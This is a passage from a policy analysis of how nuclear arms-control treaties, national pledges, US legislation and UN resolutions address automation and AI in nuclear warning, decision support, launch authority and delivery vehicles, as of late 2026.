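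The most recent text from the three largest nuclear powers does not mention AI, command or warning (Xinhua's *Full text*, 2026). In this declaration, made in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the Chinese, Russian and American presidents repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a formula from the 1980s that also appears in START. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable. Trump said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), but this is not in the declaration. On 20 November, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds to say that formal talks on nuclear arms would begin, either with Washington alone or among the three powers (Kommersant's *Рябков*, 2026). A week after the summit, Putin's aide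 Yuri Ushakov said that no separate consultations on nuclear risks were planned yet, though the foreign ministries could arrange further steps themselves (Bashinform's *Ушаков*, 2026).

### The treaty that regulated warning radars

One arms treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of May 1972, regulated warning equipment. It restricted systems for shooting down long-range missiles. Its preamble, in *Treaty Between the USA and the USSR*, states that such limits would help curb the race in offensive arms and reduce the risk of nuclear war. Neither side would need to keep adding missiles if the other could not defend itself against them.

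Large radars were difficult to regulate because they can both warn of incoming warheads and track them accurately enough to direct interceptors at them. The negotiators separated these uses by geography. Under Article VI, each side could build new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A radar on the coast detects an attack early but is exposed and badly placed to guide the defence of cities far behind it, whereas one in the interior is better protected and can follow the warheads on their final approach.

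The rule led to disputes. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. Moscow claimed it was for tracking objects in space. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it violated the treaty, and the Soviet authorities later dismantled it. Moscow, in turn, complained about new American radars in Greenland and England, which Washington defended as upgrades of existing sites.

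The case shows that states can regulate part of a warning system and catch a violation, but both depended heavily on the radar being a structure the size of a large building with a visible front. The treaty did not regulate what the computers behind the radar did with its signals, so it allowed either an automatic alarm or a team of officers. Article V banned "automatic or semi-automatic" systems only for reloading interceptor launchers quickly, because a launcher that could fire again would have made the agreed number of launchers meaningless.

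In 2002 the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty, the only treaty that regulated warning equipment. When Washington announced its decision, Putin warned that Russia would respond with nuclear weapons that are not ballistic missiles, and Carnegie India (2026) traces Poseidon and Burevestnik to that dispute. The withdrawal thus gave Russia a reason, or at least a justification, for Poseidon, the delivery vehicle that now raises the most questions about autonomy.

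### The hotline and the 1971 agreement

The agreements on accidents began with a communication problem during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the American and Soviet leaders had no quick and private way to reach each other. Two months later, at the disarmament talks in Geneva, the United States proposed direct links between capitals, according to *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. In June 1963 the two governments agreed on a teletype link, because written messages leave less room than a telephone call for mistranslation and hasty replies. The hotline and some later agreements were meant to reduce the danger of "accidental or inadvertent nuclear war" (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

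The hotline does not limit automation, but it lets a leader ask about an alarm before responding, if there is time. A President who has to order a launch by minute eight of an attack would barely have time to send one message and read the reply.

While the SALT delegations argued about launchers, a working group under them discussed accidents. It produced the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, which the two governments signed in Washington on 30 September 1971. The official American commentary, printed with the text in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, names the dangers it was meant to address: technical malfunction, human failure, a misinterpreted incident or unauthorised action. Its main duties are these:

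- **Article 1:** each party maintains and improves, "as it deems necessary", its existing organisational and technical arrangements against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons.
- **Article 2:** the parties notify each other at once of an unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of war, and the owner of the weapon makes every effort to render it harmless or destroy it.
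- **Article 3:** they notify each other at once if their missile-warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with those systems or their communications, where this could create a risk of nuclear war between them.
- **Article 4:** they give advance notice of missile launches that will go beyond their own territory in the other's direction.
- **Article 5:** in other unexplained nuclear incidents, they act so as to reduce the chance that the other will misinterpret them.

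The agreement has no expiry date, and Russia took the Soviet Union's place in it. The Soviet Union made similar agreements with France in 1976 and the United Kingdom in 1977. China has no equivalent agreement with the United States. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*, written after the Shenzhen summit, notes that Washington and Moscow still carry out a range of their Cold War risk-reduction measures, while Beijing has barely any with Washington.

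### Does the 1971 duty cover AI?

Article 1 is the only duty in a nuclear treaty that plausibly applies to AI in command. The argument for applying it is that, in the ordinary meaning of the words, a program that checks whether a launch order is genuine, or prevents a launch without one, is a "technical arrangement" against unauthorised use, and a rule that two officers must act together is an organisational one. If a government replaced such a safeguard with a learning system it could not adequately test, it would arguably have failed to "maintain" its arrangements, let alone improve them.

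The agreement's age does not defeat this argument. In a 2009 case about navigation on a river between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that when a treaty of continuing duration uses generic terms, the parties can be presumed to have intended their meaning to evolve. "Technical arrangements" is a generic term in a treaty of unlimited duration, and the drafters listed technical malfunction among their concerns. Although they did not have neural networks in mind, they did not limit the duty to the technology of 1971.

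The main weakness is the phrase "as it deems necessary", which lets each government largely judge its own safeguards. The American commentary similarly describes measures that "each considers necessary". A lawyer could still insist that a government judge in good faith. A government that knew its authentication software accepted forged orders, and did nothing, would have trouble meeting even that standard. But a government that sincerely believed AI made its forces safer would be within its rights, even if outside experts disagreed.

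Another difficulty, which matters more for warning systems, is that the drafters never settled whether "accidental or unauthorized use" in Article 1 includes a deliberate launch in response to a false alarm. If an AI classifier reported an attack that was not happening, officers accepted the report, and the President ordered retaliation, the launch would be authorised and intentional. On a strict reading, it would be a mistake but not an accident, so Article 1 would not require safeguards against it. On a wider reading, a war started by a false alarm is what people mean by accidental nuclear war, and the agreement's preamble and the commentary support that view. Article 1 covers the most dangerous use of AI in warning only on the wider reading.

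Article 3 covers false alarms more directly, but it applies only when a warning system detects something "unidentified". If a classifier confidently mislabels sunlight on clouds as a missile, the system has identified the object, though wrongly. The duty to notify might then arise only after someone doubted the label, and automation makes that doubt less likely. Article 3 also relies on a government's willingness to admit an error while it is happening. The Soviet Union is not publicly known to have notified Washington of its false alarm in September 1983.

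Article 2 is the relevant provision for delivery vehicles. If a nuclear-armed Poseidon went off course and out of contact, and a detonation seemed possible, Russia would have to warn the United States and make every effort to disable or destroy the torpedo. The article requires only the effort, and Russia would have little chance of disabling a torpedo it could not contact. The article does not require states to build weapons that can receive a command to disable or destroy themselves.

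All of this remains untested. No court has ruled on the agreement, and no government is known to have argued publicly that it does or does not cover AI. The agreement does not provide for court rulings or inspections. Under Article 7, the parties consult only "as mutually agreed", and they may discuss amendments that would further reduce the risks.

### Consultation, notification and interference

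The Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in June 1973, requires the two sides to "immediately enter into urgent consultations" if a situation appears to involve a risk of nuclear conflict. The agreement does not mention weapons control or warning, but consultation is possible only if leaders still have a decision to make. A system set to launch by itself would not breach the agreement's text, but it would undermine its purpose.

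Launch notification is more useful to the people who monitor warning systems. In 1987 the two countries agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in each capital that work around the clock and exchange treaty notices through a dedicated link separate from the hotline. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations, American officials used the link on 11 September 2001 to reassure the Kremlin that the raised American alert was not aimed at Russia. A 1988 agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice of every test of a long-range ballistic missile, from land or submarine, including the planned date, launch area and area of impact. Its preamble, reproduced by Russian Life (2009), reaffirms the 1971 agreement and lists "misinterpretation, miscalculation, or accident" as the causes of war it aims to prevent.

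A launch notice gives both human analysts and programs an innocent explanation for a heat signal at a given place and time, but it has to reach whoever interprets the signal. In January 1995, the launch of a Norwegian research rocket caused an alert that went up to President Yeltsin. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews. Automation could well improve this step, since matching a detection against a list of announced launches is simple and rule-based. The agreement does not cover torpedoes or cruise missiles, so it does not require Russia to announce a Poseidon test.

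China and Russia have had their own notification agreement since 2009. China has declined to make one with the United States, although it voluntarily gave notice of missile tests into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. France and the United Kingdom announce their launches under the Hague Code of Conduct, a 2002 political commitment on ballistic missiles.

In June 1989, American and Soviet military chiefs signed an agreement on preventing dangerous military activities. One of its rules bars each side's armed forces, when operating near the other's in peacetime, from interfering with the other's "command and control networks" in a way that could harm people or damage equipment. The rule protects these networks from outside interference but leaves each state free to automate its own. It probably does not cover a cyber intrusion from another continent, because it applies to forces operating near each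 other.

### Detargeting and the shared warning centre

In January 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin promised that by the end of May their strategic missiles would no longer be aimed at each other's countries. Russia made similar pledges with the United Kingdom and China the same year, and the United States and China followed in 1998. The purpose was to make an accidental launch less disastrous. Some American missiles must always hold target coordinates, so the United States aimed them at the open ocean.

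Detargeting is the only one of these measures that deals with data inside a weapon's computer. The pledges are political, and nobody can verify them because a missile looks the same from outside whichever coordinates it holds. Crews can also reload the wartime targets within seconds or minutes. Detargeting offers no protection against a launch that a leader orders because of a false alarm, since the order would include the targets. It does show that governments have been willing to make promises about software in nuclear forces when the promises required little of them and the other side could not check compliance.

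In June 2000, Clinton and Putin agreed to a more ambitious plan, a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow where American and Russian officers would share information on missile launches from both countries' warning systems. A trial had already succeeded at a temporary centre in Colorado, where Russian and American officers worked together over the turn of the year 2000, when people feared that computers would misread the date and fail. The permanent centre was delayed by disputes over taxes and legal liability, then by worsening relations, and was never built.

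The centre would have been the most relevant of these measures to AI in warning. If one side's software indicated an attack, officers could have checked the warning at once against data from the other side's sensors. This would have helped most with launches by third countries and with faults that both sides wanted to resolve. It would have helped less in the worst case, because a government that suspected the other side of attacking would have had little reason to trust its data.

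### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have borrowed from the American and Soviet agreements. In the Lahore memorandum of February 1999, each agreed to take national measures against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons, and to notify the other immediately of an unexplained incident that could lead to nuclear war. The wording is close to that of the 1971 American-Soviet agreement and raises a similar problem when applied to AI, because each government decides for itself what measures are enough. In 2005, the two countries promised each other at least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests, and in 2007 they agreed to notify each other of accidents relating to nuclear weapons. The last publicly known extension of the 2007 agreement was for five years, in 2017, so its present status is unclear.

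An accident tested these agreements on 9 March 2022, when India mistakenly fired a BrahMos cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. The missile had no warhead, and nobody was killed. India acknowledged the launch two days later and first blamed a technical malfunction, but later dismissed three air force officers for departing from procedure. The 2005 agreement did not apply because the missile was not ballistic and the launch was not a planned test. India could say the 2007 agreement did not apply either, because the missile carried no nuclear weapon. Pakistan complained that India had not used the existing channels to warn it. The flight lasted only a few minutes, which suggests that a duty to notify can achieve little between neighbours unless the notice is almost automatic.

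### Weapons in orbit and on the seabed

Two multilateral treaties ban nuclear weapons from places where they would normally have no crew nearby. Article IV of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids states to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The 1971 Seabed Treaty forbids them to fix nuclear weapons, or launchers designed for them, to the ocean floor more than twelve nautical miles from the coast. The drafters wanted to stop the arms race from spreading to new environments, and neither treaty contains a rule about human control. But the treaties still rule out two kinds of weapon that would have depended on remote or automatic launch.

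Neither treaty restricts warning satellites, underwater sensors or the software that interprets their data. The Seabed Treaty also does not stop Poseidon from crossing an ocean. If Russia left one on the seabed for weeks to await a signal, other governments could argue that it had emplaced a nuclear weapon there. Russia would probably have the stronger case, because the United States held when the treaty was drafted that a craft able to navigate above the seabed counts as a ship even while it rests on the bottom.

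### The agreements compared

The table shows what effect each agreement has on the four uses of automation. "None" means that a state could fully automate that function without affecting its obligations under the agreement's terms.

| Agreement | Status in late 2026 | What it regulates | Warning | Decision support | Launch authority | Delivery vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT interim agreement (1972) and SALT II (1979) | First expired in 1977; second never in force | Missile launchers and, in SALT II, bombers | Barred interference with verification satellites | None | None | Numbers only |
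| ABM Treaty (1972) | Ended in 2002 | Missile defences and large radars | Location and direction of new radars | None | None | None for offensive weapons |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Ended in 2019 | Ground-launched missiles, 500–5,500 km | Barred interference with verification satellites | None | None | Banned some uncrewed vehicles, whatever their software |
| START (1991) and New START (2010) | Expired in 2009 and 2026 | Long-range missiles, launchers, bombers, warheads | Barred interference with verification satellites | None | New START: possible notice of raised readiness | Numbers and inspections; Poseidon not covered |
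| Hotline (1963) | In force, modernised | Link between leaders | Lets leaders ask about an alarm | None | None | None |
| Accident measures agreement (1971) | In force | Safeguards and notification | Notice of unidentified objects and interference | None directly | Duty to guard against accidental or unauthorised use; may cover AI | Duty to try to disable a weapon in an incident |
| Prevention of Nuclear War (1973) | In force | Consultation in a crisis | None | None | Presupposes leaders who can still decide | None |
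| US–Soviet launch notification (1988) | In force | Notice of ballistic missile tests | Helps to explain a detection | None | None | Ballistic missiles only |
| Dangerous military activities (1989) | In force | Conduct of forces near each other | Limits some interference from outside | Same | Same | None |
| Detargeting (1994) | Political pledge, unverified | Target data stored in missiles | None | None | None | Stored targets, quickly reversible |
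| Joint Data Exchange Center (2000) | Never built | Shared launch data | Would have allowed a cross-check | None | None | None |
| India–Pakistan measures (1999, 2005, 2007) | 2007 agreement unclear; others still stand | Safeguards, accidents, test notices | Notice of ballistic tests | None | National measures against accidental or unauthorised use | Ballistic tests and nuclear accidents |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | In force | Nuclear weapons in orbit | None | None | None | Bans orbital basing |
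| Seabed Treaty (1971) | In force | Nuclear weapons on the seabed | None | None | None | Bans fixed weapons; moving torpedoes not covered |

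## What have nuclear-armed states promised about human control?

No treaty limits automation in nuclear command, so the existing rules are mostly promises governments have made alone or in small groups. Five of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly supported human control over nuclear use: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, China and India. Russia, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have made no publicly known national pledge of this kind about AI.

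The promises take two forms. The narrow form covers human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", while the broad form extends it to "all actions critical to informing and executing" that decision. Officials sometimes treat the two as interchangeable, but only the broad form plausibly covers the warning systems and software that shape a leader's decision.

### The broad formula

In one sentence of the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, released in October 2022, the United States promises to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a President's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. The sentence does not mention AI, so it applies to any technology.

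The promise comes at the end of a passage on how the United States avoids unintended escalation, which says that American safeguards exist to prevent a "misinformed, accidental, or unauthorized" launch. A misinformed launch plainly includes one that a President orders after a false alarm, so American policy covers a case that the 1971 agreement on accidents left open. The Pentagon also wrote that the most plausible scenarios would leave time for full deliberation, and that the United States can launch under attack but does not rely on doing so. The estimate that a President would have less than ten minutes to decide applies to a harder case, a surprise attack on the silo-based missiles. The Pentagon also promised to commission an independent review, ordered by Congress, of the safety and reliability of nuclear weapons, command systems and attack-warning systems.

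Three months earlier, France, the United Kingdom and the United States had issued a joint version in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper dated 29 July for that August's conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promise "human control and involvement" at every step critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. They call this long-standing policy and list it with other practices, such as giving leaders enough time to gather information in a crisis and keeping weapons under "persistent positive control".

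The two texts cover the same steps but differ on what people must do. "Control and involvement" is a looser requirement than a human in the loop, because an officer who only watches a system and can stop it is arguably involved. The joint wording may be looser because three governments with different command systems had to agree on it. In its June 2022 strategy on defence AI, the United Kingdom had also promised "human political control" of its nuclear weapons, regardless of how it used AI.

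In October 2024 the Biden administration turned the American promise into a prohibition. A White House framework on AI in national security barred agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to informing and executing the President's nuclear decisions. General Cotton of US Strategic Command repeated the promise in 2025, after President Trump had returned to office. Trump signed his own memorandum on AI in national security in June 2026, and it is unclear whether the 2024 prohibition still applies.

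Other governments may no longer rely on the American version, though the evidence is slight. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the text of UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, quotes the broad formula in its preamble but attributes it only to France and the United Kingdom. The preamble mentions the United States only for its narrower statement with China. The drafters gave no reason, and they may just have wanted to mention each country once.

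### The narrow formula

When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before. He presented it as a step forward on AI safety and risk.

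The two governments signed no text, but each published its own summary of the meeting, and Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints the two together. The summaries match almost exactly on the nuclear point, except that the presidents "stressed" the need for human control in the Chinese version and "affirmed" it in the American one. The match matters because such summaries often differ, and either government could have left out a sentence it disliked.

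Beijing left out the sentence that follows the nuclear one in the American readout, on developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Neither government mentions AI in the nuclear sentence, which is connected to AI by its place in a paragraph on the subject. China has therefore endorsed human control over nuclear use in a discussion of AI, but its own account contains no promise about military AI more generally.

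American officials had asked for a statement like this before Lima. In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms-control official at the State Department, said that the United States, France and the United Kingdom had committed to human control of nuclear weapons, and that Washington would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia. China's statement at Lima covers less. A likely reason is that the word "informing" would have extended the promise to China's satellite and radar network, which it is still building and publishes very little about.

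India used similar wording two years later. On 19 October 2026, Manish Tewari, a member of parliament, spoke for India in the General Assembly's disarmament committee. News India Times quotes him as saying that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions" and that India supports the principle that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans". The newspaper also says India supports a human in the loop, but that phrase does not appear in its quotations from Tewari.

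India's wording is slightly more specific than the one from Lima because it refers to a person taking the decision, and someone who only has control over a decision might just supervise it. But "should" is weaker than the "will" of the Western pledges, and Tewari did not say how India's own forces apply the principle. In the same statement, India said it was prepared to turn its policy of never using nuclear weapons first into a multilateral legal arrangement. There is no report that it made such an offer on human control.

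### What each formula covers

The table shows how the formulas apply to the four uses of automation. It relies on the ordinary meaning of the words because no government has published a step-by-step interpretation.

| Use | Narrow: "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Broad: "all actions critical to informing and executing" it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | No, unless an alert can set off a launch by itself | Yes, where the step is critical |
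| Decision support | No, because a person still decides | Yes, where the step is critical |
| Launch authority | The decision itself, but probably not checking and sending the order | The decision, the checking and the sending |
| Delivery vehicle | Probably not, once a person has ordered its use | Up to launch or release, and doubtful afterwards |

The difference is clearest in a false alarm. Suppose a trained classifier mistakes sunlight on clouds for a missile attack, another program recommends a nuclear response, and the President orders it. This satisfies the narrow formula, because a person decided to use nuclear weapons. The broad formula also requires human control over the warning, because the warning is critical to informing that decision.

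The broad formula is less clear about how much human control warning requires. American warning software already raises alerts before any person is involved, so if the formula required a human at every step of warning, the United States would have been in breach when it published the review. The formula must therefore mean that a person checks the information somewhere between the sensor and the President, as the officers who assess alerts do now. A government could put an AI classifier between the sensors and those officers and still claim to keep its promise.

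The word "critical" leaves more room for interpretation, since each government decides for itself which actions count as critical. For example, designers might regard a program that discards signals it classifies as harmless as routine rather than critical. But if the program discards the one signal that would have shown an alarm to be false, no officer will see that signal. Similarly, if a tool that ranks strike options leaves one out, nobody may notice the missing option.

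For launch authority, the broad formula also covers the steps after the decision. An AI system that authenticated the President's order and passed it to the missile crews would be executing the decision, so a person would have to control or take part in that step. The narrow formula does not explicitly cover a system that accepts a forged order, although one could argue that nobody controls the decision if a forged order can trick a machine into acting.

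Neither formula fits delivery vehicles well. All three Western nuclear powers have ballistic missiles, which nobody controls in flight, so these states cannot have meant that a person must control every action up to the explosion. The most sensible reading is that "executing" ends at launch, which would allow a weapon like Russia's Poseidon torpedo to steer itself for days. The argument that both formulas still apply after launch is strongest if the weapon also chooses its own target, because choosing what to strike is part of a decision to use nuclear weapons.

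Perimeter, the Soviet and Russian retaliation system, is hard to judge under the narrow formula. If officers in the bunker decide whether to launch, the system meets the formula. If it is fully automatic, Russia could still argue that a human controlled the decision by switching the system on beforehand and setting the conditions for launch. That argument is strained but not absurd under the narrow formula. It fails under the broad formula, because nobody would be involved in assessing the sensors' reports or sending the order.

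### Whether the promises bind anyone

A public promise can sometimes bind a state legally even if no other state has agreed to it. Australia and New Zealand brought cases against France at the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific. While the cases were pending, French leaders announced publicly that the tests would end. In 1974 the Court held that these statements bound France because it had made them publicly and intended to be bound.

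The pledges on human control would probably not pass that test. The American sentence is in a policy review that each administration can rewrite. The joint paper comes closest because it says what the governments "will" do, but it presents this as a description of existing policy and as something a conference could endorse. At Lima the presidents only affirmed the need for human control. A government that broke any of these promises would face political consequences, but only if others found out. None of the pledges provides for inspections or an exchange of information about the systems concerned.

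### American law

The United States is the only nuclear-armed state known to have put a statement about AI and nuclear command into legislation. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* became law in December 2024 as part of the annual defence authorisation act. In a "sense of Congress", an opinion without legal effect, Congress wrote that AI tools could improve planning and make strategic communications and early-warning networks more secure, provided they did not make critical systems easier to compromise. In a statement of policy, it declared that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", whether through the functioning of weapons, through the validation of communications from command authorities, or by weakening the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the President's decisions.

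Compared with the two formulas, the policy statement covers execution but not information, and it is more explicit about authentication than either. Only the opinion mentions warning, as an area where AI could help. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, therefore interprets it as allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications, and the text supports that reading. The provision contains no prohibition, reporting duty or penalty, so its main effect is to give members of Congress something to cite when they question officials.

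*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a stricter rule proposed in the defence bill for fiscal year 2027, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June 2026. The bill would prohibit the use of AI and autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", which would make the narrow formula binding. Four members of Congress from both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. Because it covers detonation, the ban would also seem to rule out an American weapon that, after launch, autonomously selected where to explode.

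The committee did not adopt the ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed eight days earlier in Senate bill *S. 4656* (2026). The ban would have covered AI decision support, which worries many specialists more than automated launch does. Congress, too, found it easier to agree on human control of the decision itself than on limits to AI in the analysis behind it.

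A House committee's draft takes another approach to decision support. It would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including planning and target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Read literally, this would include software for planning nuclear strikes, but the Pentagon would write the guidelines and could treat nuclear planning separately.

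None of this was law by early October. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed on 14 July because of disputes over Iran and spending. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, which describes a new programme for autonomous weapons, still treated the content of the final act as undecided.

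Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, has been in force since 2012 and was last updated in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that Liang notes has never been clearly defined. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. The directive does not exempt nuclear weapons, but it applies only to weapon systems. An uncrewed nuclear bomber that selected its own targets would need that approval, but software that classifies warning data or ranks strike options would not.

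This limited check is changing. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to report any waiver of the directive to the congressional defence committees, stating the weapon, the reasons and the expected duration. Trump's memorandum of June 2026 then ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive altogether. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the present definitions instead. For nuclear forces, the more important choice is whether a new directive would cover only weapons, as the current one does, or also the software that advises the people who use them.

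### Russia, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

Under the version of Russia's published doctrine that President Putin approved in November 2024, the President of Russia decides whether to use nuclear weapons. This implies a human decision, but the doctrine does not mention AI, and the rule is as much about which official decides as about the role of machines. The doctrine also lists "reliable" data on a missile launch against Russia or its allies among the conditions that could lead to nuclear use, but it does not specify whether a person must confirm that the data are reliable. Perimeter makes Russia's position harder to interpret because the system exists for the case in which no President is left to decide.

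Mennesson and Harjani report that Russia opposed General Assembly resolution 80/23 as premature because it believed the nuclear-weapon states should first discuss AI in nuclear command among themselves. That sequence would be reasonable if such talks were under way, but it also gives Russia a reason to withhold a pledge until they are.

North Korea has come closest to promising the opposite of human control. A law of September 2022 puts its nuclear forces under the sole command of Kim Jong Un, but also provides that if an attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" under plans made in advance. "Automatically" may mean that officers have standing orders to fire, not that a machine would launch the weapons. Standing orders require no advanced technology and seem more likely given what outsiders know of North Korean equipment. Either way,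 the threat works by suggesting that killing Kim would not prevent a launch, so a pledge to keep a leader in control of every launch would weaken it.

Pakistan's National Command Authority, which the prime minister chairs, controls the use of its nuclear weapons. Pakistan abstained on resolution 80/23. According to Mennesson and Harjani, it objected that the text ignored risks from AI and nuclear weapons outside command systems, and differences in how states run those systems and what they disclose about them. Neither objection is an argument against human control. A smaller nuclear power that fears a surprise attack has good reason to keep its arrangements obscure, even if people make every decision.

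Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it could hardly promise to keep humans in control of their use. Any pledge meant to include all nine nuclear-armed states would need wording that Israel could accept without giving up this policy. Israel could more easily accept a sentence about what "states" should do than a declaration about "our" weapons.

### The Political Declaration

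In February 2023 the United States published a draft *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a list of practices that other governments could endorse without taking on legal duties. One was to maintain human control and involvement for actions critical to informing and executing "sovereign decisions" on nuclear use, wording that came from the 2022 joint paper.

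American diplomats then revised the draft with other governments, and the version that appeared in November 2023 has no nuclear clause. More than fifty states have since endorsed the declaration. The final text does not explain the deletion, but two explanations fit what happened before and after it.

One possible explanation is that most of the countries the United States hoped to attract have no nuclear weapons, and some support a complete ban on them. A sentence about "sovereign decisions" to use nuclear weapons could look like acceptance that such decisions are legitimate. The other is that the United States preferred to pursue the commitment with the countries that have the weapons. Dean's appeal in May 2024 supports this second explanation, because he singled out China and Russia and suggested that the five nuclear-weapon states make the commitment together. Both explanations could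 be true, and both are inferences from the diplomacy around the text.

The November version of the declaration no longer specifies how far people must stay in control of the nuclear chain, but it covers military AI capabilities in general, including decision-support systems, and has no exception for nuclear forces. A state that endorses it undertakes to test such systems rigorously and to train the people who use them, partly to reduce automation bias. This is part of the preparation people need to exercise meaningful control. On its face, the commitment applies to software that advises a President about a nuclear strike. The clause on automation bias in the December 2025 draft from the Geneva talks, by comparison, applied only to autonomous weapons.

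### The REAIM summits

The formula reappeared in September 2024 at the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in Seoul. About sixty states, including the United States, the United Kingdom and France, endorsed a non-binding "Blueprint for Action". The Blueprint says it is especially crucial to maintain human control and involvement for actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use, "without prejudice" to the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons.

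That addition supports the first explanation for the 2023 deletion. It allowed a government that wants to abolish nuclear weapons to ask for human control over them in the meantime without seeming to accept the weapons themselves. Many non-nuclear states therefore endorsed the broad formula as a standard for others, which the 2022 joint paper could not achieve by itself.

China sent a delegation to Seoul but did not endorse the blueprint. Two months later, in Lima, it accepted the narrow formula. The blueprint covers much besides nuclear weapons, so China may have objected to other parts of it. Still, the sequence fits the view that Beijing will promise that humans make the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not that they control the systems that inform it. Russia has had no part in either text.

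The third summit, held in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, ended with far less support. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed its declaration. The United Kingdom and France were among them, but the United States joined China in not endorsing it. Reuters summarised the declaration's twenty principles as covering human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training. The summary mentions no nuclear clause, though the full text may still contain one. The loss of American support is a larger change than the apparent lack of a nuclear clause, because the United States had done more than any other government to promote the nuclear formula. It had written the formula, taken it to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference and endorsed it again in Seoul.

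### The new US–China dialogue

In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported. Nuclear command is not publicly known to be on the agenda. The channel could help in a nuclear crisis if one side's AI system behaved unexpectedly in a way the other side might notice. But each government would have to decide that the arrangement covers its nuclear systems, and both have reasons to exclude them.

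The dialogue would be an obvious place to build on the Lima sentence. American and Chinese officials could start by explaining what each side means by "the decision", and whether a person has to confirm a warning before it reaches the president. They could answer without revealing how their systems work. The leaders' declaration at Shenzhen in November 2026 did not instruct them to discuss these questions, and it did not repeat what Biden and Xi had said about human control.

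## What have the UN General Assembly and the nuclear treaty conferences asked for?

Most states have no nuclear weapons and can only ask the nine that do to keep people in control of them, which they have done mainly at the United Nations. On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. On 4 December 2026 the parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons made a similar appeal and, unlike the Assembly, named early-warning systems. The parties to the older Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, ended their May 2026 conference without agreeing on a document.

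### Resolution 80/23, paragraph by paragraph

Mexico led the drafting of the resolution. In the preamble, the UN General Assembly gives two reasons for concern. The first is that decisions driven by AI could weaken human control, distort the information leaders act on and shorten the time they have, especially when they are deciding whether to launch. The second is that AI systems can malfunction, intruders can exploit them, and biases in their data and design can produce "hallucinations" or other misleading results. The Assembly fears that either could lead to the "accidental, unintended or unauthorized use" of nuclear weapons. Because "unintended" comes after a passage on misleading outputs, it is easier to read it as covering a launch that a leader orders after a false alarm. The American-Soviet agreement of 1971 left it unclear whether such a launch was covered.

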